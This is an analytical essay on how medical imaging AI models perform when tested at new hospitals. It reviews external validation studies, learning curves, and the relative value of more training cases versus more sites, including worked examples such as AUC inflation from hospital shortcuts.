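*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a review from Johns Hopkins University, compared the internal and external test results of 86 deep-learning algorithms that used only images. The algorithms came from peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021. On outside data, 70 of them (81%) did worse. The score fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21, on a scale where 1 is perfect. About half of the 86 lost less than 0.05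 or nothing at all.

Kelly and colleagues could compare internal and external results for 77 of the radiology studies in their review. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the fall was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 studies. The reviewed studies used different measures, including Dice, AUC and accuracy, so the average is only a rough guide.

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), draws on less evidence. Only six CT and MRI studies from January 2022 to June 2025 met its criteria, and its table gives both an internal and an external AUC for only four of them. The review reported a median AUC fall of about 0.03 and falls of up to 24 percentage points in specificity, the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears. The 24-point fall comes from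 a single study of neck fractures. In the other three studies with both internal and external specificity, it fell by one point or rose. The review gives no AUC for the fracture study, but *SpineMAE*, a paper on a different fracture model, reports that study's AUC as 0.95 internally and 0.85 externally. Including it would raise the median fall to 0.04. The review's table also mislabels a study of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, as a test for prostate cancer.

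Reviews of single diseases also find small differences. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a review of brain tumour studies, reports a pooled AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.88 externally, a gap that chance could explain. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports a pooled sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model detects) of 0.77 internally and 0.73 externally. For melanoma of the eye, *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* found only three studies with external tests. The AUC rose in two and barely changed in the third.

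*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, a July 2026 preprint, reports a much larger loss, with a median AUC fall of 0.09 across 100 studies. The median was the same for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT, and the preprint gives no pooled estimate. There are good reasons not to rely on it. Its database search returned exactly 100 records, and all 100 qualified. By comparison, Kelly and colleagues kept 535 of 11,083 records, and Suleman and colleagues kept six of 342. The preprint also presents an analysis of 13 features of each study, but its last table marks six of them as "not extracted".

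Yu and colleagues had already looked for study features that predicted the size of the fall and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes them as saying that neither the size of the training set nor the number of institutions behind it had a significant effect. This counts against both the volume claim and the diversity claim, but only weakly, because the 86 algorithms dealt with different organs, diseases and measures, and the outside test sets were usually small. If developers collect more data for harder problems, such a comparison could easily hide the benefit of the extra data.

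An outside test can also be too easy. The outside set in the study with the largest rise was a public collection of breast ultrasound images that its researchers described as very straightforward. Yu and colleagues warn against treating such a rise as proof that a model works anywhere.

### Most models never get this test

These figures describe the minority of models that someone tested elsewhere. In Kelly and colleagues' review, 44% of studies took their data from one hospital, 12% took it from more than one, and most of the rest used public datasets. Only 31% included any external validation, and over a third of those validated on public data. A public dataset may add just one more hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that two of the best-known chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, each come from a single American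 hospital.

External testing has not clearly become more common. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published up to March 2026. The classification studies had an average AUC of 0.96, but only 18.8% of all studies tested a model externally, and none reported how much performance dropped with noise, lower resolution or a change of data source. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found that one of 13 studies reported both an internal and an external test. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, on a common skin cancer, found one external test set in 15 studies.

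Publication bias probably makes the reported drops in performance at new hospitals smaller than the true ones. A team whose model does much worse at a second hospital has little reason to publish the result, and Kelly and colleagues suspect this kind of bias because so many studies report high scores on both internal and external data. The bias could sometimes run the other way, since an independent team may find it easier to publish a large failure than an unremarkable success. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

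### Lung nodules in nine groups of patients

A model's result on a single outside test depends heavily on who the patients were. In *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on nine groups of American patients. The models estimate whether a patient with a nodule, a small spot on a chest CT, has or will soon have lung cancer. Most of the imaging models were trained on data from the National Lung Screening Trial, which scanned current and former smokers.

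Two of the eight models, Mayo and Brock, are simple formulas that calculate risk from facts such as the patient's age and the radiologist's description of the nodule, without using the scan itself. The table compares Brock with two imaging models. Sybil uses one CT, and TDViT uses a series of CTs from the same patient. "Incidental" nodules are ones that doctors found while looking for something else.

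| Patients | Brock (formula) | Sybil (one CT) | TDViT (several CTs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening trial, unseen patients with nodules | 0.789 | 0.879 | 0.790 |
| Vanderbilt, screening | – | 0.779 | – |
| Vanderbilt, incidental | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.753 |
| Pittsburgh, incidental | 0.885 | 0.889 | – |
| Colorado, incidental | 0.713 | 0.764 | – |
| Twelve centres, incidental, matched on nodule size | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.823 |
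| Vanderbilt, nodules sent for biopsy | 0.497 | 0.623 | – |

Sybil's fall from 0.88 in the trial to 0.78 in Vanderbilt's screening programme looks like a clean example of a model failing at a new site. But only 24 of the 882 Vanderbilt patients had cancer. By a standard formula, that leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 in either direction, so the fall could be chance. (The paper prints a much narrower interval of about 0.01 either way, which seems to describe the average of 1,000 resamplings rather than the uncertainty from having so few cancers.)

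The Brock column is more informative because the formula doesn't process pixels, so scanners can affect it only slightly, through what the radiologist sees and measures. Its AUC still ranged from 0.885 to 0.662 on incidental nodules, and was no better than guessing on nodules sent for biopsy. Most of that variation must come from differences between patients. At the twelve centres, the researchers had matched patients with and without cancer on nodule size, which removed one of the best clues to cancer. Sybil also had its lowest score there. Pittsburgh's patients seem to have been easy for every model, and Sybil did slightly better on them than on its home test. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a meta-analysis, found a similar pattern for such formulas, with a pooled AUC of 0.75 on nodules from screening and 0.60 on incidental ones.

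Patient selection also affects scores within a single hospital. At Vanderbilt, Sybil scored 0.779 on screening patients and 0.623 on patients whose nodules were sent for biopsy, although the CT slices were about equally thin in both groups. Doctors order a biopsy when a nodule is suspicious but not obvious, so the biopsy group lacks the easy cases. Adding training scans from more hospitals would not change that, though training on more of these difficult cases might help.

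TDViT was trained on a smaller part of the same screening trial than Sybil was, but it scored 0.823 to Sybil's 0.606 on the size-matched patients, presumably because a series of scans shows whether a nodule is growing. Another model, which combined one CT with clinical facts and a blood test, reached 0.936 at Pittsburgh, a hospital that supplied no training data. In these comparisons, more information about each patient helped without adding more hospitals. In *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li told the Radiological Society of North America that one outside test set is not enough and that models should be tested at several institutions and in several clinical settings.

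### Neck fractures in older patients

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, researchers often attribute the drop to whichever difference between the hospitals they happened to record. An example is the fracture study in Suleman and colleagues' review, whose model came from a 2022 contest to detect neck fractures on CT. According to *Performance of the Winning Algorithms* (2024), the top eight entries had an average AUC of 0.96, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94% on the contest's scans.

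The outside test used 100 scans, half of them with a fracture, from a trauma centre that had not contributed to the contest. The model's sensitivity was 86%, about the same as before, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. It raised a false alarm for 15 of the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with the three expected from the contest results. The AUC also fell, so changing the alarm threshold would not have fully restored its performance.

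Suleman and colleagues describe the new patients as elderly and suggest that changes in older spines, or poorer scans, caused the model's errors. Worn joints can resemble injuries, but the average age was 58 at the trauma centre and 53.5 in the contest, with a standard deviation of about 22 years in both. That is a small age difference to explain five times as many false alarms.

Scanning technique may also affect performance at new hospitals. When researchers ran seven of the contest's leading models on 1,828 emergency scans from a different trauma centre, average specificity was 93% on scans without a contrast agent and 72% on scans with one. The contrast agent itself may not explain this gap, because doctors choose which patients get contrast, and those patients may have worse injuries.

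### Separating the patients from the scanner

Some of the most alarming figures on population shift come from tests that cannot separate it from other causes. *SAGE* (2026) introduces a set of South Asian endoscopy images, taken with a camera inside the digestive tract. Models trained on a European collection lost 0.75 and 0.67 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The paper attributes this to population and calls for more geographically diverse data. But a loss that large suggests that something besides the patients' anatomy had changed. The European and South Asian datasets used different categories, which the researchers had to map onto one another, and F1 also depends on prevalence.

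Comparing subgroups within one institution removes some of these differences. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) did this for chest X-rays and found that performance was 3% lower for non-white patients, 5% lower for outpatients, and 6% lower on Fujifilm machines than on the best-performing make. The researchers think mislabelled image files explain the Fujifilm result. They attribute the outpatient result to more varied protocols and conditions, but they measured performance with AUPRC, which is lower when a disease is rarer. If outpatients are healthier, as they probably are, some of the 5% gap comes from lower disease rates rather than less accurate predictions. Lower disease rates may also explain some of the 3% gap for non-white patients.

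*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* comes closer to separating the effects of equipment and patients. Three AI systems performed significantly better on images from Philips machines than on images from GE machines, although the screening sites had women of similar age and breast density, and a similar share had cancer. When the researchers set the alarm threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by more than 400% for two of the systems and by 63% for the third. The equipment mattered more here than the patient characteristics that the study recorded.

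Another way to account for patients who are hard to diagnose is to compare a model with a radiologist reading the same scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did this with British mammograms and found no notable differences between the AI and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The evidence for small groups is limited. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 0.048 lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 0.160 lower to no difference. Such checks are also rare. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found no study that had planned in advance to report performance by ethnicity.

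Population differences can also remain after a correction for scanner differences. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) separated each scan into a description of the anatomy and one of the contrast produced by the scanner. The anatomy carried most of the information that lets a program predict a patient's demographic group, while the contrast carried only a weak signal that did not transfer between sites. Harmonising brain scans would therefore leave most of this information in place. The balance may differ for chest X-rays, because the paper cites earlier evidence that the way those images are taken contributes substantially to demographic predictability.

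In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to divide a fall in performance between its causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. For example, a model might score 0.80 at the hospital that supplied its training data, 0.76 if only the scanner changes, 0.74 if only the labelling changes, and 0.66 if both change. Changing the scanner lowers the score by 0.04 if it happens first and by 0.08 if it happens second, so its share of the loss is the average, 0.06. The same calculation gives labelling a share of 0.08, and the two shares add up to the full loss of 0.14.

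The team applied this to software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, using data from four centres and seven annotators. When the annotator changed, labelling was the largest cause, accounting for 7.4% of the Dice score on average. When the centre changed, image acquisition was the largest, at 6.5%. The standard deviations, 8.9% and 9.1%, were larger than the averages, so the causes of one model's failure are a poor guide to the causes of another's. Still, labelling mattered about as much as image acquisition in this task.

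### How much of the fall is a correction

A model's score may fall at a new hospital partly because its score at the original hospital was too high. Varoquaux and Cheplygina list several ways in which developers overestimate a model's performance. Some put scans of the same person in both the training and test sets, so the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Others choose which image features to use based on all the data, including the test cases. Many adjust a model repeatedly until its test score improves. If the original score is too high for reasons like these, part of the fall would also have appeared with new patients from the first hospital.

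Choosing the best of several model versions by their test scores inflates the reported score, especially when the test set is small. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUC of 0.80, on 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. If the versions' chance errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 0.88. At another hospital with identical scanners and patients, it will score around 0.80, and the developer will report a fall of 0.08. With 2,000 sick and 2,000 healthy patients, the best version would score only about 0.81. Real versions of a model resemble each other, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it is in the range of many published falls.

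Varoquaux and Cheplygina looked for this problem in eight medical imaging contests on the website Kaggle, which scores each entry on two test sets. In five contests, an entry's score typically differed between the two sets by more than the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores dropped on the second set by more than that gap, a sign that entrants had fitted their models to the first. The winner's lead was clearly larger than the noise in only two contests.

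Later evidence partly supports the objection. The oesophageal cancer review found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones declined. This could mean that teams got better at raising their internal scores without building better models, or that the external tests got harder. Some internal scores are also hard to believe. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Model for Accurate Detection and Classification* reports 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity for neck fractures, well above the averages of the best eight contest entries.

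But inflated internal scores cannot explain the largest failures. The contest organisers scored the fracture models on scans hidden from the entrants, yet when researchers later ran seven of the models on emergency scans, the average AUC was only 0.88 to 0.89. The Moorfields retinal system also did well on new patients before it failed on another maker's device. A shortcut also raises the internal score, as in the 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, but in that case the outside test exposes a real fault in the model.

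Correction probably accounts for a good part of the falls of 0.03 to 0.05 and much less of those above 0.10, although the large reviews did not separate it from other causes. Developers could measure its share with fairly little extra work by testing the finished model on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data before testing it elsewhere. Any drop at that stage is a correction, and only the further drop at the second hospital might be fixed by more diverse training data.

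## Learning curves: more cases compared with more sites

When a model does worse at a new hospital, its developers cannot tell from the drop alone whether to collect more cases from the hospital they already have or to recruit other hospitals. Researchers can train the same model on training sets of different sizes and plot its score against the number of cases, which gives a learning curve. If all the cases come from one site, the curve shows how much additional volume helps. To test whether diversity helps, researchers keep the number of cases about the same and change the number of sites.

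### The power law

Many learning curves roughly follow a power law:

f(x) = αx^k

In the power law f(x) = αx^k, x is the number of training cases and f(x) is the model's score. The constant α sets the overall level, and the exponent k sets how quickly the score rises. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^k, whether from 1,000 cases to 2,000 or from one million to two million. If k is 0.1, each doubling raises the score by 7.2%. If k is 0.01, each doubling raises it by 0.7%, and a gain of 7.2% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much data.

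With so small an exponent, the curve looks like a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Each step along that axis takes ten times as much data as the one before, which is easy to miss because the line suggests steady progress.

The formula must fail eventually, because it grows without limit and no AUC or AUPRC can exceed 1. Some researchers use a version with a ceiling, f(x) = α − β/x^γ, where α is the score the model approaches, and β and γ set the size of the remaining gap and how fast it closes. Developers can fit a curve to results from a few small training sets and use it to predict whether more data would be worth collecting. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026), for example, uses results from 500, 1,000 and 5,000 heart ultrasound images to predict the result for 10,000.

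### Up to 3.5 million X-rays from one institution

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, by Maximilian Ilse and colleagues at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, tests the volume claim on an unusually large scale. The team started with two public foundation models, MedImageInsight (which learns by matching images to their written reports) and RAD-DINO (which learns from images alone). They continued training both on sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, one million and 3.5 million chest X-rays, all from Mayo. They then froze each model, trained a small classifier on top of it, and averaged the classifier's AUPRC over 19 findings and a "no finding" label.

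The fitted exponent was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Doubling the data therefore raises the AUPRC by 0.84% for MedImageInsight, for instance from 0.500 to 0.504, and by 0.28% for RAD-DINO. To improve MedImageInsight's score by 10%, Mayo would need about 2,800 times as many images, or roughly ten billion. Ilse and colleagues also conclude that better average performance may take billions of images, and they recommend choosing data for the findings that models handle badly instead of simply collecting more.

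The published coefficients reproduce the measured scores only roughly. For MedImageInsight, α is 0.447, and 0.447 × 3,500,000^0.012 gives 0.536, while the measured score was 0.528. For RAD-DINO, the formula gives 0.495, while the measured score was 0.504. Rounding explains part of the difference, since an exponent of 0.0115 would lower the MedImageInsight prediction to 0.532. The fit shows that the gains are small, but it is too rough to forecast a score precisely.

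These exponents probably understate the value of data to a developer who starts from nothing. The public models had already been trained on about 500,000 and 840,000 chest X-rays, so the curve begins after the easiest gains. The classifier on top also used the same 1.5 million or so labelled images at every point on the curve, so the experiment measures the value of extra pretraining images, not extra labelled cases. However, some of the improvement may come from more computation rather than more data, because training took 20 minutes on the smallest set and 41 hours on the largest.

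The gains also differed widely between findings. With all 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight's AUPRC rose from 0.451 to 0.518 for rib fractures and from 0.768 to 0.816 for collapsed lungs, but only from 0.844 to 0.854 for fluid around the lungs. Rib fractures appear in 2.3% of the images and fluid around the lungs in 10.4%.

The team also tested the models on VinDr, a public collection of Vietnamese chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUPRC before and after training on all the Mayo images.

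| Test images | Model | Public version | After 3.5 million Mayo images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | MedImageInsight | 0.503 | 0.528 |
| Mayo | RAD-DINO | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| VinDr | MedImageInsight | 0.520 | 0.589 |
| VinDr | RAD-DINO | 0.602 | 0.577 |

Both models improved at Mayo, but on VinDr RAD-DINO got worse while the other model improved. Ilse and colleagues suspect that RAD-DINO lost some of what it had learned from its original training images, which resembled VinDr's images more than Mayo's do. VinDr was a lenient outside test, because the classifier on top had trained on other VinDr images, and a small one, with about 900 test images.

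RAD-DINO's development makes this plausible. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), which introduced the model, describes an original training set of 838,000 images from several collections. The developers enlarged this set in stages, and performance on VinDr improved when they added X-rays of outpatients, who have a wider range of findings. They also trained a version on 197,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, a single-hospital collection. When the two versions were used as image encoders for automatic report writing, their F1 scores for 14 findings were nearly equal on MIMIC-CXR, at 0.315 and 0.319. On a collection from elsewhere, the version with more varied training data scored 0.255 and the single-hospital version 0.238, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Because size and variety increased together, these experiments cannot show which of the two helped.

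MedImageInsight's gain on VinDr is evidence that images from one institution can improve a model for patients elsewhere. A Thai system trained on 874,858 chest X-rays from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok also supports this. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that the system's average AUC was 0.994 on new cases from Siriraj and 0.970 on cases from 13 other hospitals. The second result is good for a model trained on data from a single hospital, although the share of sick-healthy pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.6% to 3%.

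### Learning curves for other scans

The flat average curve at Mayo is fairly typical of large foundation models. *DALE-CT* (2026) describes a chest CT model whose AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.816 when the training set grew from about 25,000 scans to 287,000, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Its developers changed several other things at the same time and do not treat the comparison as a scaling law. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), training on more brain scans raised the AUC by 1.3%, about as much as using a larger model did.

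The benefit of more data can also depend on model size. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) used recordings of brain activity from more than 200 datasets and found that extra data helped large models more than small ones. A flat learning curve may therefore mean that the model is too small to use the extra scans. The study also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, more data improved more tasks than a bigger model did.

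Learning curves are steeper where datasets are still small. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) trained several networks to outline the heart's arteries on X-ray images, and all of them were still improving when the training images ran out. The best network matched most of the others with half as many training images, so choosing it over them helped about as much as doubling the data. This matters for the claim that training data is the main limit, because a new network usually costs much less than a new set of labelled scans.

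### Thirty thousand local images

The most practical result from Mayo is that relatively small amounts of local data were enough to improve performance on some tasks. After continued training on 30,000 local images, MedImageInsight was already significantly better than its public version at classifying findings at Mayo, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. About 100,000 were also enough for both models to beat their public versions at recognising tubes and catheters. In report writing, neither model beat its public version on the main measure of clinical findings until it had trained on a million local images.

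A large hospital can find 30,000 chest X-rays in its own archive. The Boston team took three months to assemble 22,852 abdominal CTs and did not need another institution's permission. For a model meant to work at one hospital, a modest number of that hospital's scans can be more useful than hundreds of thousands from elsewhere. This weakens the case for pooling scans worldwide to fix local failures, but does not eliminate it, because both models were first trained on pooled public collections and a small clinic may have neither the scans nor the staff to retrain a model.

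Mammography researchers have successfully retrained models with far fewer images. In *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography*, four models retrained on 20 patients from a new collection reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.92, and all four reached 0.95 with 72 patients. *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* reports that retraining an American model on Australian mammograms raised its AUC from 0.824 to 0.883. Partner institutions received *nnFoundation* (2026), a family of models for three-dimensional scans, and retrained the models on their own data without sending any scans back. Starting from these models helped most where local data were scarce.

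Local retraining does not always work. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt an ultrasound model to a cheap handheld probe. Retraining on two images made its measurements significantly worse. They improved steadily from four images upwards, but were never significantly better than the unmodified model's. This was partly because the new tracings of the head, used as labels, differed from the hospital's recorded measurements by 10 millimetres on average. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, a study of bowel lesions seen through an endoscope, a second hospital trained its own model. That model found more of the low-grade lesions than the first hospital's model, but fewer of the high-grade ones and fewer deeply invasive cancers, which are the most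 dangerous to miss.

### The same number of scans from more places

None of these curves separates the effect of volume from that of diversity. The developers of the heart-artery dataset tried leaving out one centre at a time, but the centres differed in size, so each omission also changed the number of training images.

In *Convolutional Neural Net Learning Can Achieve Production-Level Brain Segmentation*, Fletcher, DeCarli and colleagues (2021) varied both the number of training scans and the number of cohorts, where each cohort was the participants in one research study. They trained a network to outline the space inside the skull on MRI, using 11 cohorts that each supplied between 74 and 2,849 training scans. They trained the network 42 times: once on each cohort alone, ten times each on combinations of two, four and eight cohorts, and once on all 11. They tested every version on the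 same 939 scans.

| Cohorts in training | Training runs | Median Dice | Standard deviation | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.977 | 0.032 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.982 | 0.012 | 0.979 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.984 | 0.005 | 0.983 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

Training on more than 2,000 scans from a single cohort gave results no more consistent than training on 74 scans. With around 2,000 training scans, using eight cohorts gave more consistent results than using two or four. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so extra computation cannot explain the difference.

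More varied training data mainly prevented large errors. The median score hardly changed, but the standard deviation fell to an eighth of its original value, and the largest errors in volume fell from nearly 50% to about 5%. Most of the benefit came from the first four cohorts.

The experiment's design favours diversity, because 784 of the 939 test scans came from the same 11 cohorts that supplied the training data. Adding a cohort to the training set therefore made part of the test internal rather than external, which must account for some of the improvement. It is also unclear what the extra cohorts contributed. The two largest already included 16 and 11 scanner models, yet training on either one alone did not give good results, so the number of scanner models is probably not the whole explanation.

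Smaller experiments have had mixed results. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), on tracing nerve fibres in the brain, compared a model trained on 20 subjects from six sites with one trained on 20 subjects from a single site. The six-site model had a Dice score of 64.5 out of 100 and the single-site model 62.7. The six-site model led by about the same margin at the site that supplied all of the single-site model's training data, which is odd if varied data helps by preparing a model for unfamiliar sites. With so few subjects, the gap could be due to chance.

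In *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021), adding up to three more centres to the training set improved the outlining of the heart on MRI only when the researchers used no data augmentation. For this task, artificial changes to the images substituted for the variety of real data from more centres, which they did not do in the Duke and liver experiments.

Where variety does help, a handful of sources often supplies most of the benefit. In the slide experiment by Carloni and colleagues, the gains levelled off at five scanner types. *Exploring the limits of localization* reports a similar pattern outside imaging, in models that predict kidney injury. As the number of hospitals rose from one to 23, about half of the total gain in AUC came by the fourth. However, adding hospitals increased the number of patients as well as the variety.

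The reverse experiment keeps variety constant and changes the number of images. *Segment anything in medical images* reports such a test of MedSAM, a general tool for outlining structures in medical images. The model was trained on 10,000 images, 100,000 images and the full set of about a million, with the smaller sets drawn evenly from the whole. Performance improved significantly as the training set grew, on both internal and external tests. More cases can therefore help at unfamiliar sites if the collection is already varied.

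All these comparisons measure diversity by counting sites, cohorts or scanners. This is crude, because two hospitals with the same scanner and similar patients may add less variety than two departments of one hospital. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) points out that the field has no clear definition of diversity and that the term's meaning varies between papers.

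### One clinic, four clinics or someone else's

A clinic that wants a model can train one on its own patients, buy one trained by others, or train one jointly with other clinics. Schreier, Attanasi and Laaksonen (2020), in *Generalization vs. Specificity*, compared these options for software that outlines organs before radiotherapy. All three worked for Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment. They had scans from four clinics for each of three body regions. The table gives the median Dice score on each clinic's patients.

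| Region and clinic | Patients at the clinic | Trained on that clinic | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breast, A | 83 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Female breast, B | 64 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Female breast, C | 86 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Female breast, D | 47 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.929 |
| Female pelvis, A | 79 | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.724 |
| Female pelvis, B | 14 | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.809 |
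| Female pelvis, C | 7 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.817 |
| Female pelvis, D | 92 | 0.763 | 0.724 | 0.793 |
| Male pelvis, A | 76 | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.825 |
| Male pelvis, B | 20 | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.834 |
| Male pelvis, C | 25 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| Male pelvis, D | 55 | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.814 |

Whether a clinic's own model did better than the outsiders' model depended largely on the clinic's size. All five clinics with fewer than 50 patients did better with the outsiders' model. Of the seven larger ones, five did better with their own, one tied and one did worse. Many of these differences are small and not statistically significant, but the pattern is fairly regular. Training on all four clinics was the safest choice, as it beat the clinic's own model in ten of the 12 rows and lost by no more than 0.002 in the other two.

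The joint models also had more training data, so Schreier and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of patients. The result then depended on the body region. For the breast, the joint model was as good as the single-clinic models or better. For the female pelvis there was no clear difference, and for the male pelvis the single-clinic models performed better.

A likely reason is that the outlines were more consistent for some regions than for others. One group of experts had outlined the breasts, and another had outlined or corrected the female pelvis scans, so each of those regions had consistent labels. The average breast volume was about 1,200 cubic centimetres at the British and American clinics and 800 to 950 at the Italian and French ones, and training on a mixture of patients helped for this region. In the male pelvis, each hospital had supplied its own outlines, and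 hospitals disagree about matters such as where the rectum ends. A model trained on data from several hospitals therefore learns a mixture of conventions that doesn't quite match the local one.

A later study of the same question found that local conventions had a strong effect. In *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston trained networks from the company RaySearch on 30 to 39 local patients per cancer site. They compared these with the company's ready-made models, which used the same design and more data. The local models were significantly better for 14 of 24 structures. The average Dice score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 in the head and neck, from 0.87 to 0.92 around the prostate and from 0.67 to 0.80 in the breast.

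The company's breast outlines correctly followed published guidelines that leave out the skin and the chest muscle, while the Houston hospital's outlines had included both. The model learned the hospital's convention from thirty-odd local patients, and it would not have learned this from a larger collection of scans from around the world.

### Tasks that need few cases

A good foundation model can greatly reduce the number of labelled cases a new task needs. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers for 21 chest X-ray findings on top of four networks, and fitted the power law with a ceiling to results from at most 50 positive cases. For a lung mass, the fitted curve reached an AUC of 0.90 at 53 positive cases with the best foundation model, and at more than a million with an older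 network trained on everyday photographs. Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases per finding are often enough.

The study's results call for some caution. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the curve predicted an AUC of 0.90 after 67 cases, but the measured AUC with all the available cases was 0.81. For broken collarbones, even the most favourable of the four networks' curves put the requirement at about 172,000 positive cases. All the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, so the study cannot show whether a classifier trained with 50 local cases works at another hospital.

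A single prostate MRI examination produces several series of images, and researchers must identify the type of each before they can train a model on them. In *Automatic sequence identification in multicentric prostate multiparametric MRI datasets for clinical machine-learning*, de Almeida, Castro Verde and colleagues (2025) trained software to do this from the descriptive fields in the image files, without using the images themselves. They had 31,053 series from 11 centres, but in most cases performance stopped improving after 600 to 3,000 series, or roughly 80 to 400 examinations. The better of their two methods then had F1 scores of about 0.97 or higher on new cases from the same centres.

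The software performed worse when de Almeida and colleagues left one centre out of the training data and tested on it. Two types of series remained easy to recognise, but for the other three the F1 score fell by 0.15 to 0.18 more than it did for the reference type. The training data still included thousands of series from the other centres, far more than the software needed according to the learning curve, but no examples of how the excluded centre filled in its files.

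## Experiments that pool data from several hospitals

In the radiotherapy study by Schreier and colleagues, pooling scans from four clinics usually helped. The task was to outline organs that every patient has, so knowing which clinic a scan came from reveals little about the right answer. In diagnosis, however, if pneumonia is much more common in one hospital's scans than in another's, a model trained on both can use the hospital as a shortcut to the answer.

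### Scoring well by recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

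The team first ranked the NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital alone, giving every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. This ranking had an AUC of 0.861.

| Hospital | Score given to every patient | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 9 | 20 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 80 |

In this example, hospital A has 9 sick and 20 healthy patients, and hospital B has 1 sick and 80 healthy. The model gives every patient at A the same score and every patient at B the same lower score. There are 10 × 100 = 1,000 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in the 9 × 80 = 720 pairs where the sick patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, and lower in the 1 × 20 = 20 pairs where the hospitals are reversed. The other 260 pairs are from the same hospital, so they are ties, which count as half.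 The AUC is therefore (720 + 130)/1,000 = 0.85. Within each hospital, however, the AUC is only 0.5, so a doctor at either one could not use the scores to identify which patients are sick.

There is a quicker way to get the same number. If p is the share of sick patients who come from the high-prevalence hospital and q is the share of healthy patients who come from the other one, ranking by hospital gives

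AUC = (p + q)/2

Here p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, which again gives 0.85.

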